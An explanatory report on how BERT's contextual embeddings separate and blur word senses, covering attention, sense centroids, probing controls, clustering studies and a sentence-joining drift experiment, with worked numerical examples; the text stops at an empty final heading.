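# How BERT's contextual embeddings separate and blur the senses of a word

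## Word senses, and how BERT represents a word in context

BERT is a language model, a neural network trained on a large body of text, that researchers at Google released in October 2018. Given a passage of English, it produces a vector, or list of numbers, for each word or piece of a word. The numbers depend on the surrounding text, so "bat" has one vector in a sentence about caves and another in a sentence about baseball. Researchers call such a vector a contextual embedding. Treating the numbers as coordinates makes each use of a word a point in space. Researchers can then check whether uses of "bat" for the animal lie in one region and uses for the baseball bat in another, and which uses fall between them.

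### Senses of a word

A word sense is one of the meanings a word form can have, roughly what a dictionary lists as a numbered definition. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Word Senses and WordNet*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, define it as "a discrete representation of one aspect of the meaning of a word". "Discrete" means that senses are separate items with nothing between them, whereas a vector can lie anywhere in a continuous space.

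In homonymy, one form has unrelated meanings, such as the bat that flies and the bat that hits a ball. In polysemy, the senses are related, as with lamb the animal and lamb the meat. Some writers, including Jurafsky and Martin, use "polysemy" for both. A word's meaning can also shift with context while its sense stays the same. *Word Meaning Is Both Categorical and Continuous* (Trott and Bergen, 2023) gives the example of "runs", which evokes a slightly different action in "the boy runs" and "the cheetah runs", although a dictionary would not list these as separate senses.

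About 7% of English words are homonyms and about 84% are polysemous, according to a 2004 estimate by the psychologist Jennifer Rodd and colleagues, cited by Trott and Bergen. Counts like these rely on dictionaries. In *The Advantages and Disadvantages of Semantic Ambiguity*, Rodd, Gaskell and Marslen-Wilson (2000) treated a word with two or more separate dictionary entries as having unrelated meanings, and counted its related senses from the numbered items. A word can have both kinds of ambiguity. *Semantic ambiguity effects on traditional Chinese character naming* gives the example of "bank", which has two entries in the Wordsmyth dictionary with six senses under each.

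The 84% seems hard to reconcile with Penn's university lecture slides, *Word sense disambiguation*, which report that 79% of the words in one large dictionary-like database have a single sense. Much of the gap probably comes from rare words, which make up much of a big dictionary and seldom have a second meaning. Common words more often have several senses, and Penn also reports that 84% of the word occurrences in the British National Corpus, a large sample of British English, belong to words with more than one sense. The match with the earlier 84% seems to be a coincidence, since that figure counts words and this one counts occurrences. A model that reads ordinary text therefore encounters polysemy constantly and homonymy only occasionally, so good results on a homonym like "bat" are weak evidence that it can handle a polysemous word like "lamb".

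The distinction between related senses and unrelated meanings also affects how fast people recognize words. Rodd and colleagues asked volunteers to decide as quickly as they could whether a string of letters or sounds was an English word. The volunteers responded faster to words with many related senses and slower to words with unrelated meanings, though the slowing was statistically clear only for spoken words.

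A common test for whether two uses of a word are different senses is to put both into one phrase. Flights can serve breakfast, and an airline can serve Philadelphia, but Jurafsky and Martin point out that "Does Air France serve breakfast and Philadelphia?" sounds wrong, which suggests two senses of "serve". Linguists still dispute where to split senses because the tests conflict. Trott and Bergen explain that painting a portrait and painting stripes on a car park seem to use one sense of "paint" in some sentences and two in others.

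Experimenters usually avoid the dispute by adopting an existing list of senses. For English, they mostly use WordNet, a database in which experts at Princeton grouped words into sets of synonyms, one set per concept. Loureiro, Jorge and Camacho-Collados (2021) report in *LMMS Reloaded* that version 3.0 has 147,306 words and phrases with 206,949 senses between them. WordNet makes fine distinctions. It gives the noun "bass" eight senses, three to do with fish and five with music, and it lists the singer with the lowest voice separately from the voice itself. Vectors that separate fish from music but mix up the singer and the voice would capture the distinction most people care about, but would still produce errors when judged against WordNet.

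An experiment needs both a list of senses and sentences in which someone has marked the sense of each word. SemCor is a collection of English text marked with WordNet senses. Coenen, Reif and colleagues took 33,362 senses from it for *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019). In one of their examples, "went" means moving from one place to another in "went to London" and entering a state in "went prone on his stomach".

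### What goes wrong with one vector per word

Before contextual embeddings, the usual methods were word2vec and GloVe, which learn one fixed vector for each word from the words that tend to occur near it. This static vector is the same in every sentence, so it cannot show which sense a given sentence uses. It is also a compromise between all the word's contexts, which for "mouse" include sentences about cheese and traps as well as sentences about screens and cursors.

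The compromise also distorts the positions of other words. By the triangle inequality, the distance from "rat" to "keyboard" is at most the distance from "rat" to "mouse" plus the distance from "mouse" to "keyboard". If "mouse" lies within 1 unit of each, then "rat" and "keyboard" lie at most 2 units apart, even if no text ever mentions them together. So either "rat" and "keyboard" are too close together, or "mouse" is too far from at least one of them. Loureiro and colleagues describe this merging of senses, usually called the meaning conflation deficiency, and trace the later interest in sense-specific vectors to it.

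### One sentence through BERT

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes the design of BERT-base, the version that most studies use. BERT-base first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 words and word pieces. The sentence "The bat flew out of the cave." yields eight tokens, counting the full stop, and the software adds a marker at the start and another at the end. A rarer word would be split into several pieces.

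A sense boundary separates uses of a word that count as one sense from uses that count as another. Neither spelling nor tokenisation reveals this boundary. For example, the word for the animal and the word for the piece of sports equipment enter BERT as the same token, "bat".

Each token then receives a starting vector of 768 numbers, the sum of three learned vectors. One represents the token, one its position in the sequence, and one whether it belongs to the first or second stretch of text (BERT can take two at a time). The vector for "bat" is still effectively static at this point, because "bat" in a sentence about baseball would start with the same numbers if it were at the same position.

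Context comes in through twelve layers, one after another, and the part of each layer that moves information between tokens is attention. From every token's current vector, attention computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update "bat", it multiplies the query of "bat" with the key of each token in the sequence, which gives one score per token, and turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. It then takes the weighted average of the values. With q, k and v for query, key and value, and d for the length of a key:

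weight of token j for token i = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) ÷ Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

result for token i = Σⱼ (weight of token j for token i) × vⱼ

Suppose the weights for "bat" were 0.4 on "flew", 0.3 on "cave", 0.2 on "bat" itself and 0.1 spread over the rest. The weighted average would then come mostly from "flew" and "cave". Every token in the input gets some weight, even if it is irrelevant to the meaning of "bat", because the exponential function used to compute the weights is never zero. BERT-base computes twelve such averages in parallel in every layer, each with its own learned queries, keys and values. The layer combines them, adds the result to the token's existing vector, and passes the sum through a small network that processes each token separately.

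The average includes tokens on both sides of the word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Masked Language Models*, contrast this with the left-to-right design of models that generate text, where a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. In the example, everything that identifies the bat as an animal comes after the noun, so a left-to-right model would have to compute its vector for "bat" from only "The" and "bat" itself.

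BERT has twelve layers, though one already covers the whole sentence. Part of the reason may be that the clues are often ambiguous themselves. LibreTexts' *Lexical ambiguity*, a chapter of an online textbook by the linguist Paul Kroeger, quotes a sentence in which "rare ferns grow on the steep banks of the burn", a burn being a Scottish stream. "Rare", "steep", "banks" and "burn" all have other senses, and a reader settles each with the help of the others. In BERT's first layer, the vector for "banks" can draw only on a vector for "burn" that could still mean an injury. By the second layer, the vector for "burn" has already absorbed something of "banks" and "ferns", so it is a better clue.

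BERT-base has 110 million parameters, which are set during training. Devlin and colleagues used about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens at random and trained the network to predict what those tokens had been. They replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a blank marker and 10% with random tokens, and left the other 10% unchanged. They didn't blank out every chosen token because text outside training contains no blanks, and the vectors have to be useful there too. For each chosen token, the network uses the final vector to assign a probability to every entry in the vocabulary, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right entry. At the same time, they trained the network to predict whether one stretch of text really followed another.

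BERT is trained without sense labels. The correct answer for a hidden "bat" is the same vocabulary entry whether it means the animal or the club, so the penalty contains no term for sense. Any separation of senses in BERT's vectors must be a by-product of learning to predict words, because predicting them well requires keeping track of differences in context, such as those between text about the animal and text about the club.

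The outcome is one vector of 768 numbers per token after each layer, which gives a researcher twelve versions of "bat" to choose from.

BERT is old and very small by current standards. Meta's Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters, is more than three thousand times its size. Researchers still study BERT largely because it is easy to study. Google published the code and the trained models, guides such as *BERT Word Embeddings Tutorial* (McCormick, 2019) show beginners how to produce the vectors, and Coenen and colleagues ran their experiments on MacBooks. This report also covers later models where researchers have used them to test the same point.

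### Comparing the vectors

The usual yardstick is cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction. One multiplies the vectors number by number, adds up the products, and divides by the two lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity, a convenient but imperfect measure, is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Cosine distance is one minus the similarity. In a class exercise on samsclass.info, the BERT vectors for "bank" in "bank robber" and "bank vault" have a similarity of 0.94, compared with 0.69 for "bank robber" and "river bank".

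Comparing single pairs of embeddings is noisy, so researchers often compare an embedding with a sense centroid instead. A sense centroid is the average of the embeddings of all occurrences of a word in one sense in a labelled collection such as SemCor.

Two dimensions are enough to see how this works. Say that three occurrences of "bat" the animal lie at (3, 1), (4, 1) and (5, 1), and three of "bat" the club at (1, 3), (1, 4) and (1, 5). The centroids are (4, 1) and (1, 4). Now a new occurrence turns up at (3, 2). Its similarity to the animal centroid is

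(3×4 + 2×1) ÷ (√13 × √17) = 14 ÷ 14.87 ≈ 0.94

and to the club centroid

(3×1 + 2×4) ÷ (√13 × √17) = 11 ÷ 14.87 ≈ 0.74

so the nearest-centroid rule labels it an animal. Had the new vector been twice as long, at (6, 4), both similarities would have been the same, because cosine ignores length.

A probe, by contrast, is a simple classifier or linear map that a researcher trains on a model's vectors to test what information they hold, leaving the model itself unchanged. In the example, a probe could learn the rule "first number minus second number", where a positive result means animal and a negative one means club. The rule gets all six labelled points right and gives +1 for the new one. Its boundary is a straight line between the two groups, which becomes a flat surface with 768 numbers. A probe's success shows that the information can be extracted from the vectors, but not whether BERT uses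 it in its own predictions.

All of this is easiest when the context points to one sense, as it normally does, according to Kroeger's chapter on LibreTexts. The harder case is a multi-sense cue, an ambiguous word whose surrounding text supports more than one of its senses. Puns provide examples, such as "The batteries were given out free of charge", where "batteries" favours electricity and "free of" favours money. The chapter also cites Edith Wharton's story "Xingu", in which the members of a ladies' club discuss something "deep in places", which they take for a work of philosophy but which turns out to be a river in Brazil.

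A human reader can hold both meanings of a pun in mind, or notice one of them late. BERT has only one vector for the word at each layer. In the two-dimensional example, a vector at (3, 3) has a similarity of about 0.86 to both centroids, and the probe gives it a score of zero. The vector could be there because the writer intended both senses, as in a pun, or because the writer meant only the animal and a nearby mention of baseball shifted it.

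## Separate regions without clear gaps: what maps and classifiers of BERT's vectors show

One way to check whether BERT separates the senses of a word is to plot its vectors for many uses of that word. Coenen and colleagues released a tool for this, Context Atlas. The user enters a word and picks a layer of BERT-base. The tool finds 1,000 sentences containing the word in the introductions of English-language Wikipedia articles, runs them through the model and collects the word's vector from that layer for each sentence. The UMAP algorithm then reduces each vector from 768 numbers to two, so that each sentence becomes a dot on a map.

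### Maps of "die" and "class"

On the map for "die", the dots form three distinct clusters, one for each of three meanings. Within one cluster, the sentences are roughly ordered by how many people die. Dictionaries don't list one death and a hundred deaths as separate senses of "die", so the vectors evidently reflect more than the word's sense.

*Language, Context, and Geometry in Neural Networks*, a set of notes by Coenen, Reif and colleagues on the same work, describes the map for "class". One cluster holds sentences about the working or middle class, and another holds school classes. Class-action lawsuits and the equivalence classes of mathematics have clusters of their own. "Walk" splits into nouns ("take a walk") and verbs ("they walk"). Those two uses mean nearly the same thing, so a cluster may reflect grammar rather than meaning.

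The maps change from layer to layer. At the first layer, a word with one main sense, such as "happy", forms a spiral of sentences ordered by the word's position in them, while "class" already has clusters of meaning there. Clusters are often most distinct in the middle layers and partly merge in the later ones. Coenen and colleagues conjecture that the later layers may discard some information to serve a higher-level task, or that the clusters may blend because most of the attention in those layers goes to the markers at the start and end of the text.

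A UMAP map can't preserve all the distances among 1,000 points in 768 dimensions, because it gives each point only two coordinates. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021) found in *On UMAP's true loss function* that the algorithm in effect optimises only for which points are near neighbours, not for their original degrees of similarity. If the uses of a word formed two groups with only a slight thinning between them, most points would still have their nearest neighbours in their own group, and the map could show a wide gap where the original space has hardly any.

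*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) is mostly about t-SNE, an older mapping method, but it includes a comparison with UMAP. UMAP drew much the same picture for a real dataset of single cells and for an artificial one whose points all lay at almost equal distances from one another. The size and position of clusters on a map also need not match the original space, as *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) points out. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026), a review of 136 papers, describes reading distances between clusters off such maps as an increasingly common mistake. In *Understanding UMAP*, Coenen and Pearce, two members of the BERT team, credit UMAP with keeping more of the overall structure than t-SNE does. It can still distort that structure a good deal.

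The map for "die" is therefore good evidence that uses with similar meanings lie close together in BERT's space, but weak evidence that the space between the clusters is empty.

### Choosing the nearest sense average

Coenen and colleagues also tested the vectors without a map, using word sense disambiguation, the task of choosing which listed sense a word has in a given sentence. They computed a sense centroid for each sense in SemCor, then gave each new occurrence the sense of the nearest centroid. If a word never appeared in SemCor, the classifier chose its most common sense. They took the procedure from *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018), which introduced ELMo, an earlier model that also computes a separate vector for each occurrence.

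The scores are F1, which combines precision (the share of answers that are right) with recall (the share of all test items answered correctly). When a system answers every item, F1 is the percentage correct. Coenen and colleagues report 71.1 for BERT, 70.1 for ELMo and 64.8 for always choosing the most common sense. The ELMo figure seems to be a mistake, because in the ELMo paper 70.1 is the score of a 2016 system by Iacobacci and colleagues, and the better of ELMo's two layers scores 69.0. That would make BERT's lead over ELMo closer to two points than one. However, the two papers report different scores for always choosing the most common sense (64.8 and 65.9), so their set-ups may not match exactly.

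Always choosing a word's most common sense gets only 35.2% of the items wrong, because most words appear mainly in one sense. Using BERT's vectors lowers the error rate to 28.9%, a reduction of a little under a fifth. The vectors clearly contain information about sense, but the improvement is smaller than one would expect from the maps. Some of the remaining errors probably come from WordNet's very fine sense distinctions, which may not be the right standard.

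Classifier accuracy rose steadily through the layers, but the clusters on the maps looked most distinct in the middle layers. A layer can apparently have more distinct clusters and still be less useful for identifying a word's sense, unless the clusters look more distinct partly because of UMAP.

Coenen and colleagues then tried to improve on the raw vectors with a probe. They trained a matrix to transform them so that occurrences of the same sense would point in more similar directions and occurrences of different senses in less similar ones. The quantity they minimised was roughly

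(average cosine similarity between different senses) − (average cosine similarity within a sense)

They stopped counting either average once it had moved more than 0.1 from its starting value. Without this limit, training only pushed apart clusters that were already far apart. For comparison, they transformed the vectors with random matrices of the same shapes. The table gives the percentage correct for final-layer vectors and the trained matrix's lead in percentage points.

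| Dimensions | Trained matrix | Random matrix | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 71.26 | 70.74 | 0.52 |
| 512 | 71.52 | 70.51 | 1.01 |
| 256 | 71.29 | 69.92 | 1.37 |
| 128 | 71.21 | 69.56 | 1.65 |
| 64 | 70.19 | 68.00 | 2.19 |
| 32 | 68.01 | 64.62 | 3.39 |
| 16 | 65.34 | 61.01 | 4.33 |

The best trained matrix reaches 71.5, only 0.4 points above the untransformed vectors. A random matrix of the same size gets within about a point of that score. That makes sense because a random transformation into several hundred dimensions roughly preserves the angles between vectors, and those angles were already informative. Nearly all of the score therefore comes from how BERT arranges its vectors rather than from training the probe.

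Training matters more when there are fewer dimensions. At 16 dimensions, the trained matrix leads by more than four points, although it barely beats always choosing a word's most common sense. With 128 dimensions, it does as well as with the full 768. Coenen and colleagues take this as a sign that sense information occupies a smaller part of the space, which would leave other directions to represent grammar.

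### What a successful probe proves

A probe may score well because the vectors encode the property being tested or because the probe itself learned the task. A flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn almost any labelling, provided that the vectors preserve the information in the text. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to distinguish these two explanations in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*.

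Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, where a probe labels each word as a singular noun, a past-tense verb and so on, out of 45 options. For the control task, they assigned every word form one of the 45 tags at random. "Bat" might get the tag for adverbs, and would then keep it in every sentence. There is no rule to discover, so a probe can do well only by memorising the tag of each form. They call the difference between the two scores selectivity:

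selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the network's high control score shows that it can memorise nearly everything, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about the vectors.

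This favours simple methods such as a linear probe or a nearest-centroid rule. But the control task doesn't carry over directly to word senses, because it gives every occurrence of "bat" the same label, while different occurrences can have different senses. A suitable control would shuffle the sense labels among the occurrences of "bat" and test how well a probe learned the shuffled labels. The random matrices in the 2019 study are a different kind of control, which isolates what training the matrix adds.

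Control tasks have critics. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe reached 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of those compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. The vectors carry the word's identity, which determines the label in a control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the length of the message needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of models, still presents selectivity as the check on high probe accuracy.

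### Separable regions need not form clusters

Even when a probe passes every control, its accuracy doesn't show whether there is a gap between two senses. Suppose 200 uses of "lamb" are dots spread evenly over a rectangle. Uses about the living animal fill the left half and uses about meat fill the right, with sentences about livestock markets and butchers near the middle. A vertical line down the middle divides the senses without error, even though there is no gap between them. The senses are linearly separable, which means that a straight line, or a flat surface in more dimensions, can divide their vectors.

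Without the labels, the data is one even rectangle of dots, with no reason to divide it at five centimetres rather than at four or six. It lacks clusterability, the degree to which vectors fall into groups with gaps between them, found without using sense labels. A cloud of vectors may also have an obvious gap that doesn't separate the senses, such as one between nouns and verbs with both senses of the word on each side.

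The nearest-centroid rule would get a perfect score on the rectangle. The centroids would lie at 2.5 and 7.5 centimetres, and the boundary halfway between them. The rule draws a flat boundary with cosine similarity as well. If a and b are two centroids scaled to length one, a vector x is equally similar to both when

x · (a − b) = 0

which is the equation of a flat surface. So the score of 71.1 measures how well flat boundaries divide the senses, and the only evidence in the 2019 study for gaps between them comes from the maps.

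In *How does BERT capture semantics?*, Yenicelik, Schmidt and Kilcher (2020) tested the two properties separately on BERT's last layer, using WordNet senses and SemCor sentences.

To measure separability, they trained a linear classifier on up to 500 occurrences of a word and tested it on held-out occurrences. In 768 dimensions, a flat surface can split up to 769 points in almost any way, as long as the points don't line up in some special pattern, so a perfect split of 500 training points would not be evidence of separability. They therefore first compressed the vectors with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data varies most.

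Yenicelik and colleagues report average accuracy in distinguishing the two most common senses of "was", "one" and "is". It was 0.74 with ten dimensions, 0.80 with 20, 0.87 with 50, 0.83 with 75 and 0.89 with 100. They had balanced the two senses by repeating examples of the rarer one, so guessing would give about 0.5. Other words and larger numbers of senses gave similar results. They conclude that senses are linearly separable "to a reasonable extent", and that BERT's space contains regions of meaning.

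To test whether the vectors form clusters, the researchers ran five algorithms that determine the number of clusters from the data. With default settings, none found distinct clusters. The researchers then tried 300 combinations of settings for each algorithm to find the clusters that best matched WordNet's senses, measuring the match with the adjusted Rand index.

The index works on pairs of occurrences. It counts the pairs that share both a cluster and a sense, then corrects for the number that would do so by chance:

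index = (pairs together in both − number expected by chance) ÷ (highest possible number − number expected by chance)

The "highest possible number" is the average of two counts, the pairs that share a sense and the pairs that share a cluster. Take three uses of "bat" the animal and three of "bat" the club, and suppose that an algorithm puts one club in with the animals. There are 15 pairs in all. Six share a sense, seven share a cluster and four share both. Chance would give 6 × 7 ÷ 15 = 2.8, so the index is

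(4 − 2.8) ÷ (6.5 − 2.8) ≈ 0.32

A perfect match scores 1 and random grouping scores about 0. Misplacing one bat out of six lowers the index to 0.32, so it penalizes errors much more than percentage correct does.

The best algorithm, a modified version of Chinese Whispers, reached 0.457. It links vectors whose cosine similarity is above a cut-off, then passes messages along the links until groups emerge. The other algorithms scored between 0.170 and 0.316. Yenicelik and colleagues required at least 0.7 to call the overlap significant. They conclude that the regions in BERT's space pass seamlessly into one another.

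A score of 0.457 can mean that most occurrences were grouped correctly. For a word with two equally common senses and many occurrences, the index comes to (1 − 2e)², where e is the share of occurrences in the wrong group, so 0.457 means about 16% misplaced and 0.7 about 8%. This is only a rough guide, because real words have more senses and a less even split, but the best clustering may not have been much less accurate than the linear classifier. But 0.457 is the highest value from a search that used the sense labels to pick the settings, so someone without labels would probably do worse.

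The clusters for "arms" suggest what went wrong. The best algorithm found four. One is about weapons, as in the arms race. Yenicelik and colleagues say the other three are about a person's arms, divided by sentiment: frightened (a woman in handcuffs), loving (someone swept up and kissed) and confident. However, their sample sentence for the confident cluster is about the robotic arms of a space shuttle. At least part of that split looks like a difference in meaning, so the example is weaker evidence that sentiment rather than sense organises the space.

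The study's evidence is also narrow. The main figures for separability come from three words, two of which are forms of "be", because few words occur often enough in SemCor. The researchers tuned the clustering on six words and tested it on six more. Some of these words, such as "pizza", were chosen because they have only one recorded sense. The 20 directions kept for clustering probably held less than half of the variation in the vectors, since 20 directions held 44% in the separability test. A gap between senses might not lie along the directions that vary most, so an algorithm's failure to find clusters is weaker evidence than the word "seamlessly" implies. Later writers have still tended to accept the conclusion. *Lost in Disambiguation*, by Capone, Auriemma and colleagues, cites the study as consistent with the idea that polysemy is a gradual continuum.

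### Grouping uses without sense labels

Word sense induction provides a larger test of clusterability. The task is to sort a word's occurrences into senses without labelled examples or a list of senses to choose from. In *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved*, Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch (2026) argue that the usual test sets contain too many words with several senses. They built a new test set from SemCor that keeps the natural mix, with about 10,000 occurrences each of nouns, verbs and adjectives.

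No unsupervised system beat the rule of putting all of a word's occurrences into one group, which scored 73.6. The best earlier system, PolyLM, scored 73.0, and clusters of vectors from BERT-large, a bigger version of BERT, scored 71.1. This measure differs from the one in the nearest-centroid test, so the matching 71.1 there is a coincidence. The researchers also asked language models to sort each word's sentences by sense. GPT-4o scored 66.9, and two Llama 3 models scored 64.2 and 59.7. The Llama models tended to stop following the task after about 300 sentences. All three models are well behind those of late 2026, so their results are poor evidence about what current models can do.

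The one-group rule is harder to beat than it sounds. For each occurrence, the measure takes the share of its group that has the same sense and the share of its sense that is in the group, then averages each share over all occurrences. If a word occurs ten times, nine of them in one sense, putting all ten together gives averages of 0.82 and 1, for a combined score of 0.90. Words in this test set have about two senses on average, and many have just one, so a system that splits words into too many groups loses points. On verbs, which have more senses, BERT-large's clusters scored about the same as the rule, 65.8 against 65.7. On an older test set made up mostly of ambiguous words, PolyLM scored 66.7 and the rule 61.2.

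The most effective remedy was a dictionary. Mosolova and colleagues used Wiktionary to adjust the BERT vectors, to supply example sentences that had to stay together, and to set the number of groups for each word. This method scored 76.0 on the final test portion, compared with 74.4 for the one-group rule. The result fits the rectangle of lambs, where the vectors are in a sensible order but outside information is needed to decide where to divide them. It also supports Yenicelik and colleagues on a far larger vocabulary, although part of the difficulty is working out which words have several senses.

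### Some words divide more cleanly than others

The clear map of "die" may be typical of some words, and the failed clustering of "arms" typical of others. In *Let's Play Mono-Poly*, Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2021) tested whether BERT's vectors fall into groups more readily for words like "rock", whose senses of stone and music are easy to tell apart, than for words like "book", which can mean the object or its content.

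They used a collection of 56 words with ten sentences each. Annotators had rated how similar the word's meaning was in each pair of sentences, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (the same). When annotators agree closely about a word, its senses are presumably clear. Garí Soler and Apidianaki clustered the ten BERT vectors for each word and measured the quality of the clusters with the silhouette. For each vector, with a as its average distance to the others in its cluster and b as its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster, the silhouette is

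(b − a) ÷ (the larger of a and b)

The silhouette score approaches 1 for tight clusters that lie far apart. At the tenth of the twelve layers, a word's average silhouette had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the annotators' agreement. An earlier method based on substitute words chosen by people reached 0.34 at most. Words whose senses people find clear thus tend to have vectors that form neater groups.

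The correlation is probably somewhat inflated, since the researchers report the best layer for each method on a small set of words. A good silhouette also doesn't prove that there is a gap, because points spread evenly along a line and cut in the middle would still average about 0.6. The study does show that the amount of structure differs from word to word, in line with human judgement. The main separability test of Yenicelik and colleagues used three words, "was", "one" and "is", for which few people would expect clear divisions.

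Another experiment by Garí Soler and Apidianaki may help explain why regions touch. They took ten sentences for each of 836 words, half of which had one sense and half several, and averaged the cosine similarities between each word's ten vectors. The average was lower for words with several senses, even when all ten sentences used the same sense. For example, the vectors for "room" in the sense of a chamber should spread out more than those for "hotel". The researchers suggest that words with several senses appeared in more varied contexts in BERT's training data. Frequency could also explain the difference, since these words are much more common, but in sentences with a natural mix of senses the pattern held after the researchers balanced the groups for frequency. If each sense of an ambiguous word covers a wider area, the regions of two related senses are more likely to touch.

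### What lies between two senses

These studies all examine vectors from real sentences, which may be too few to show what lies between them. In *Putting Words in BERT's Mouth*, Karidi, Zhou and colleagues (2021) explored the space with artificial vectors instead. They identified each vector's sense from BERT's own predictions rather than with a probe, because probes can learn accidental patterns in their training examples.

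In "The event is in London", "in" refers to a place. Researchers searched for an input vector that, when given to BERT instead of the normal one for "in", would produce an output as close as possible to the contextual embedding of "in" from this sentence. They then replaced "London" with a blank and had BERT fill it, using the artificial vector for "in". If BERT predicts other cities, the vector has the sense of place; if it predicts months, the vector has the sense of time. Across 94 sentences covering eight verbs and prepositions, BERT's top prediction fitted the intended sense 77.6% of the time with the artificial vector, compared with 39.8% with the normal one.

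Karidi and colleagues then moved the vector and watched the predictions change. Small moves in random directions mostly preserved the sense, which suggests that a region around each vector shares its sense. Larger moves sometimes led to what they call sense voids, where the predictions were nonsensical. For "The event is in Canada", BERT began to predict "annual", "amateur" and "contested".

Karidi and colleagues also moved in a straight line between the vectors for two senses of a word, for 40 pairs of sentences. Between "in London" and "in August", the predictions at the start were all cities. Four tenths of the way along they were Toronto, London, June, Dublin and Melbourne, and at eight tenths they were all months. Averaged over the pairs, the change was gradual. Abrupt switches at different points in each pair could also produce a gradual average, and some pairs did have a sharp boundary,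 but the researchers describe departures from the gradual trend as rare.

The voids can be consistent with the seamless regions that Yenicelik and colleagues found, because the voids concern artificial vectors and the clustering results concern real occurrences. A void is a place where an artificial vector produces no intelligible sense. BERT was not trained on such vectors, and perhaps no real sentence leads there. Real occurrences could still form an unbroken band that passes around the voids. The straight line also runs through the space of inputs, which BERT's twelve layers may bend considerably in producing the final vectors. The mixture of cities and months is more informative than the voids, because it shows that BERT can treat a single vector for "in" as partly about place and partly about time.

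## A second sense in the same sentence: the experiment that joined two contexts

Karidi and colleagues moved artificial vectors between senses. In their 2019 study, Coenen and colleagues moved the vectors of real words by changing only the surrounding text. They reasoned that if the position of a word's vector encodes its sense, and BERT computes that position from context, then adding context for another sense should pull the vector towards that sense.

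### Joining sentences with "and"

The experiment used 25,096 pairs of sentences from SemCor. The two sentences in a pair share a keyword but use it in different senses. In one pair, the keyword is "went". One man "went to London and spent the winter talking to men of wealth", and another "went prone on his stomach, the better to pursue his examination".

The researchers compared each keyword with two sense centroids. For the "went" in the London sentence, the matching centroid is the one for moving from one place to another, and the opposing centroid is the one for entering a state. For the other "went", the two centroids swap roles. The researchers ran each sentence through BERT-base separately and calculated

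similarity ratio = cos(keyword, matching centroid) ÷ cos(keyword, opposing centroid)

A ratio above 1 means that the vector points more towards its own sense than towards the other. A ratio below 1 counts as a misclassification, because the nearest-centroid rule would pick the wrong sense. The researchers next joined the two sentences with "and", gave BERT the combined sentence, and recalculated the ratios.

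The average ratio was lower in the joined sentences at every layer. The table gives the final-layer results for BERT's own vectors and for the same vectors multiplied by the trained matrix from the researchers' sense probe.

| Vectors | Ratio, separate | Ratio, joined | Errors, separate | Errors, joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's own | 1.43 | 1.28 | 2.43% | 8.23% |
| After the trained matrix | 1.88 | 1.58 | 2.27% | 7.31% |

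Joining the sentences more than triples the error rate, but nearly 92% of the keywords are still closer to the centroid of the correct sense. Guessing between the two centroids would get half of them right.

The matrix raises the ratios a good deal, as expected, since the researchers trained it to push different senses apart, but it removes few errors. Joining the sentences cuts the ratio's excess over 1 by about a third, both without the matrix (from 0.43 to 0.28) and with it (from 0.88 to 0.58). If the vectors had drifted mainly along directions unrelated to sense, such as those for grammar, the matrix should have removed much of the effect. The drift therefore seems to affect the part of the vector that carries the sense. The matrix may have had an unfair advantage, though, because its training sentences also came from SemCor.

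### A toy version of the drift

A small calculation shows how a mixture of contexts can push a word over a sense boundary. Put the matching centroid at (1, 0) and the opposing one at (0, 1). Suppose that the keyword's vector is just the weighted average that attention computes, with cues for the right sense contributing (1, 0) and cues for the other sense (0, 1). If the right cues get a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.3, the vector is (0.7, 0.3). Its length cancels out of the ratio, which is

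0.7 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 2.33

With weights of 0.45 and 0.55, the ratio is

0.45 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.82

and the nearest-centroid rule misreads the word. The vector moves smoothly as the weights change, but the answer flips all at once when the two weights are equal.

Attention has less power over a real word than this suggests, because each BERT layer adds the result of attention to the vector that the word already has. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured how much of a token's new vector comes from the other tokens:

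context share = length of the context's part ÷ (length of the context's part + length of the token's own part)

Based on attention weights alone, other tokens contributed an average of 97.1% of a token's new vector in BERT-base. When the researchers also counted the token's existing vector and the rescaling that follows, the figure was 18.8% per layer. For RoBERTa, which has much the same design but different training, it was 16.2%.

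A more realistic toy word might start at (0.8, 0.2), a ratio of 4. Suppose every layer keeps 80% of the word's vector and takes the other 20% from a context of (0.45, 0.55), which favours the wrong sense. After one layer the word is at (0.73, 0.27), a ratio of 2.7, and it crosses the boundary only at the ninth layer. This kind of misreading happens only if a misleading context keeps its influence through most of the network.

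Real centroids are also much closer together than (1, 0) and (0, 1). A vector exactly on its own centroid has a ratio of 1 divided by the similarity of the two centroids, which is 1.43 for a similarity of 0.7 but only 1.05 for a similarity of 0.95. When two senses are that close, a slight drift is enough to produce an error.

### How far to trust the error rates

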